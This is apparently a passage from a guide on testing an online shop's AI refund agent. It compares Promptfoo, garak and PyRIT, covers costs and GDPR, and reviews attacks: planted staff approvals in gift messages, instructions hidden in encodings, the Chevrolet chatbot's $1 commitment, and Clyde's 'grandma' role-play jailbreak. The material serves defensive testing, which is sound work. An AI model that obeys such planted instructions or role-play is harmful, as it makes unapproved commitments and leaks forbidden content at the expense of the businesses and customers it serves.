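Repairs can also fit the tests too closely. After the attack through the headphones' gift message, someone might add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore staff approvals in gift messages. The known test would pass, but the same note in a product review might still work. To detect this, the shop can hold back 60 ordinary scenarios and five hostile ones, and show the people making repairs only the overall result. If someone has to read a held-back scenario to understand a failure, the shop moves that scenario into the ordinary suite and replaces it with a new one. The shop should run the held-back set only before major releases, because each result reveals a little about the set and gives the team another chance to pass by luck.

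The ordinary suite has to keep growing as well. Maiorano's grew from 59 to 133 scenarios in four weeks, and the success rate fell as the tests became harder. Someone who saw only the success rates might have concluded that the assistant was getting worse. The shop should therefore compare versions on the scenarios they share.

### When the underlying model changes

A new model can improve an application in one respect and make it worse in another. GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer harmful outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests, but simple persuasive attacks worked much more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

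NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the documentation for a free testing tool, gives an older example. Some attacks hide instructions in an encoding, a way of writing text as other characters. An early GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings that garak tried, while the newer ChatGPT was vulnerable to many more. This is probably because a model must decode an instruction before it can follow it, so greater ability created a new weakness.

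These results compare different models, not one shop's agent before and after a replacement, so they show that results can get better or worse but can't be used to predict by how much. The shop should run both versions through the full suite, with the same simulated customers, attacker and judge, and compare them scenario by scenario. Both might complete 91% of valid requests, for instance, while the new one fails with 15 kinds of customer that the old one served well. Chatrath and colleagues' results suggest that the shop also needs to recheck how many cases require an employee, even if the success rate hasn't changed.

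If the model's developer offers versions that don't change, the shop should use one, so that the model changes only when the shop is ready to test a new version.

### Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT

The shop doesn't have to write all its testing software. Three free, open-source tools can do much of the attack testing, and all three can test a complete application as well as a model on its own.

Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes a tool that generates attacks from a description of the application. The builder picks plugins, which each look for one kind of failure, and strategies, which are ways of delivering the attack. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, sends prompts from more than 190 probes and checks the replies with programs called detectors. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a toolkit for security teams, with a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for attacking by hand, and a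 programming framework for building new attacks.

| | Promptfoo | garak 0.18.0 | PyRIT 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Regular tests of one application | Broad scans for known weaknesses | Attacks that a security team designs itself |
| Examples of what it tests | Unauthorised data access, unapproved commitments, leaks between sessions, planted instructions | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked system prompts, invented software packages | Jailbreaks, data leakage, scams, psychological harm |
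| How it reaches an application | A configured target, with separate inputs if necessary | Web interfaces or Python functions | Web interfaces or an automated browser |
| Ordinary quality tests | Yes, including a simulated user | Some, such as invented facts | Not its main purpose |

Promptfoo's default settings are too weak for a release decision. It generates five tests per plugin, in English, and five passes out of five rule out only failure rates above about 45%. The shop would need to run more tests per plugin, add Spanish and Chinese, and describe its returns policy. It can also set Promptfoo's limit on message length to 200 characters, the most its website allows in a gift message.

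None of the tools comes with the shop's rules on which refunds are forbidden. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that PyRIT can score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall, but doesn't by itself detect whether the agent tried to. Any such tool therefore has to be connected to the shop's records of tool calls. The underlying evaluation, Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), used GPT-4 as a target and is partly out of date. It criticises PyRIT for having no official library of attacks, but Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* now lists ready-made scenarios in several families. Microsoft's description of version 1.2.1 still mentions no built-in way to watch tool calls.

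The shop could reasonably use Promptfoo in its quick suite and run garak whenever it changes models. PyRIT would be more useful to a company whose security staff have time to write attacks.

### OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents. The sale had not closed at that point, but according to its code page, Promptfoo "is now part of OpenAI" and remains open source under the permissive MIT licence. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead.

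A company that sells models therefore owns a tool that builders use to compare its models with its competitors'. That is a conflict of interest, though not evidence of biased results. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting many developers' models. Anyone can read the open-source code and copy it if the project changes direction.

Promptfoo runs some of the testing on its own servers, where outsiders can't inspect it. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, this includes the plugins for online shops, indirect prompt injection and unauthorised data access. The configuration page lists an OpenAI model as the default for writing attacks. Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about whether one setting changes the model that writes the attacks or only the one that grades them, so a builder should check which models actually ran.

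For everyday repairs, who owns the testing tool hardly matters, since a leaked address is a fault whichever tool finds it. Ownership matters more when the shop is choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, or wants to show a business customer an independent test. To choose a model, the shop should use its own checker and repeat some of the attacks with another tool. For an independent test, it should hire an outside firm and ask which tools and judges the firm uses. Garak and PyRIT don't avoid the problem entirely, because their developers, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also sell AI products.

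### What the testing costs

Promptfoo estimates that a single round of automated attacks costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many tokens it uses. The shop's full suite costs $600 for the attacks, which is within that range, and $270 for the ordinary conversations. Running a quick suite after each of 20 changes a month would add about $450. The actual price depends on the models that play the agent, the customer and the attacker.

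The free version of Promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A probe is one request to the application, so 4,000 attempts with three messages each would use 12,000 probes and exceed the limit. Promptfoo doesn't publish its prices for larger customers. Of six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), only Enkrypt AI lists prices, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

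Staff time may well cost more than running the models. If the judge flags 500 transcripts and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 25 hours. At $40 an hour, that comes to $1,000, which is more than the cost of running the full suite.

### Three failures after release

Generated attacks could very probably have found the flaw that led a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe for $1. Promptfoo now has a plugin that tests for unapproved business commitments, and an attacking model told to obtain an absurd price would soon try something like Chris Bakke's prompt. Simulated customers with ordinary goals would probably have missed the flaw, because few customers try to rewrite a chatbot's instructions. The test would also have needed to count the agreement itself as a failure, because the chatbot sold nothing and a checker that looked only for completed sales would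 have recorded a pass.

Discord introduced Clyde gradually, starting with a small share of its servers, and 74% of the moderators who used it were happy with it. Users then got forbidden content from it through role-play, most famously by asking it to imitate a grandmother. Ordinary simulated users might have reproduced the good survey result without revealing this weakness. Garak now includes a probe called "grandma", but this test is obvious in hindsight. A builder in early 2023 would have needed an automated attacker that tried role-play without being instructed to, or a few imaginative human testers, to find the weakness.

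The more recent case is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, launched in January 2026. Microsoft reports that a security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run commands on a user's computer after a single click. Within the first week, more than 1,800 installations were leaking passwords or access keys. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, some of which posed as trading bots.

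Simulated users would have found almost none of these problems. A generated attack could have tested whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an add-on, but the one-click fault was in the software that connected the browser to the agent, so finding it required an ordinary security audit, as did finding the outdated video software in Microsoft's earlier case. Whether an installation is exposed also depends on how users set up the product, so its developers would have had to test the default settings and scan the internet for publicly accessible copies.

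### Turning live conversations into tests

A gradual launch gives the shop some real conversations before all its customers depend on the agent. If 2% of its monthly customers use the new version, the shop will have 2,000 conversations to learn from. Maiorano's suite grew similarly, from employees' use of the assistant before its wider release.

The shop can start by reading conversations that probably went wrong, such as those with a complaint, a reversed refund, a failed tool call or a transfer to an employee. Discord also watched for trends in hostile messages and gave users a way to report problems. But customers don't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed or refunds they shouldn't have received, so staff should also read a random sample of conversations.

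Suppose a customer writes that an order went to her sister's flat and that she wants the refund on her sister's card. Staff would turn this into a scenario with an invented customer and order, the same goal, and a rule for the right outcome. They would then vary the wording and the relationship between the customer and the cardholder, and put some versions in the held-back set. They can also use live conversations to update how often each intent occurs in the tests, since the success rate after launch depends on the mix of intents in real use.

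Customers wrote those messages to get help, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. It also requires companies to keep only the personal data they need. Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual story, a date and a small town can still identify someone. The safest approach is to write a new scenario about the same problem and delete the original messages on the normal schedule. The shop should also tell customers how it uses their conversations and restrict which employees can read them.

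Testing tools can send this data to companies the builder doesn't expect. If the builder hasn't set up their own OpenAI key or ChatGPT login, Promptfoo sends the prompt, the application's response and the grading instructions to its own servers for grading. With a key, most of this goes to the builder's model provider instead, but some plugins still need Promptfoo's servers. A shop that replays real customer messages could pass them to a company that isn't named in its privacy notice. Testing with invented customers avoids most of this risk, as long as the test database contains no real records.

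### Laws and standards

Most of the detailed guidance is voluntary, including Singapore's Starter Kit and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is binding only if a contract or a customer requires it. Some participants in the assurance pilot wanted a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation.

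The GDPR requires companies that handle personal data to have security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether their protections work. This duty applies to many ordinary applications, such as a shop's refund agent with access to the addresses of customers in the EU. The law doesn't specifically require simulated users or generated attacks, so the shop can choose its methods, but it would struggle to defend an agent whose access to customer data it had never tested.

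The EU's AI Act is more specific, but its testing rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must test these systems before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. A shop's refund agent wouldn't normally fall into this class. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so the builder of a high-risk system has to check which ones already apply.

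Promptfoo can arrange its results under headings from the AI Act, the GDPR, ISO 42001 and other frameworks, and by default it includes every framework it supports. This helps a company find the tests relevant to each framework, but it doesn't show that the company complies. These laws and standards also have requirements that attacks on a chatbot can't test, such as those on record-keeping and staff responsibilities.
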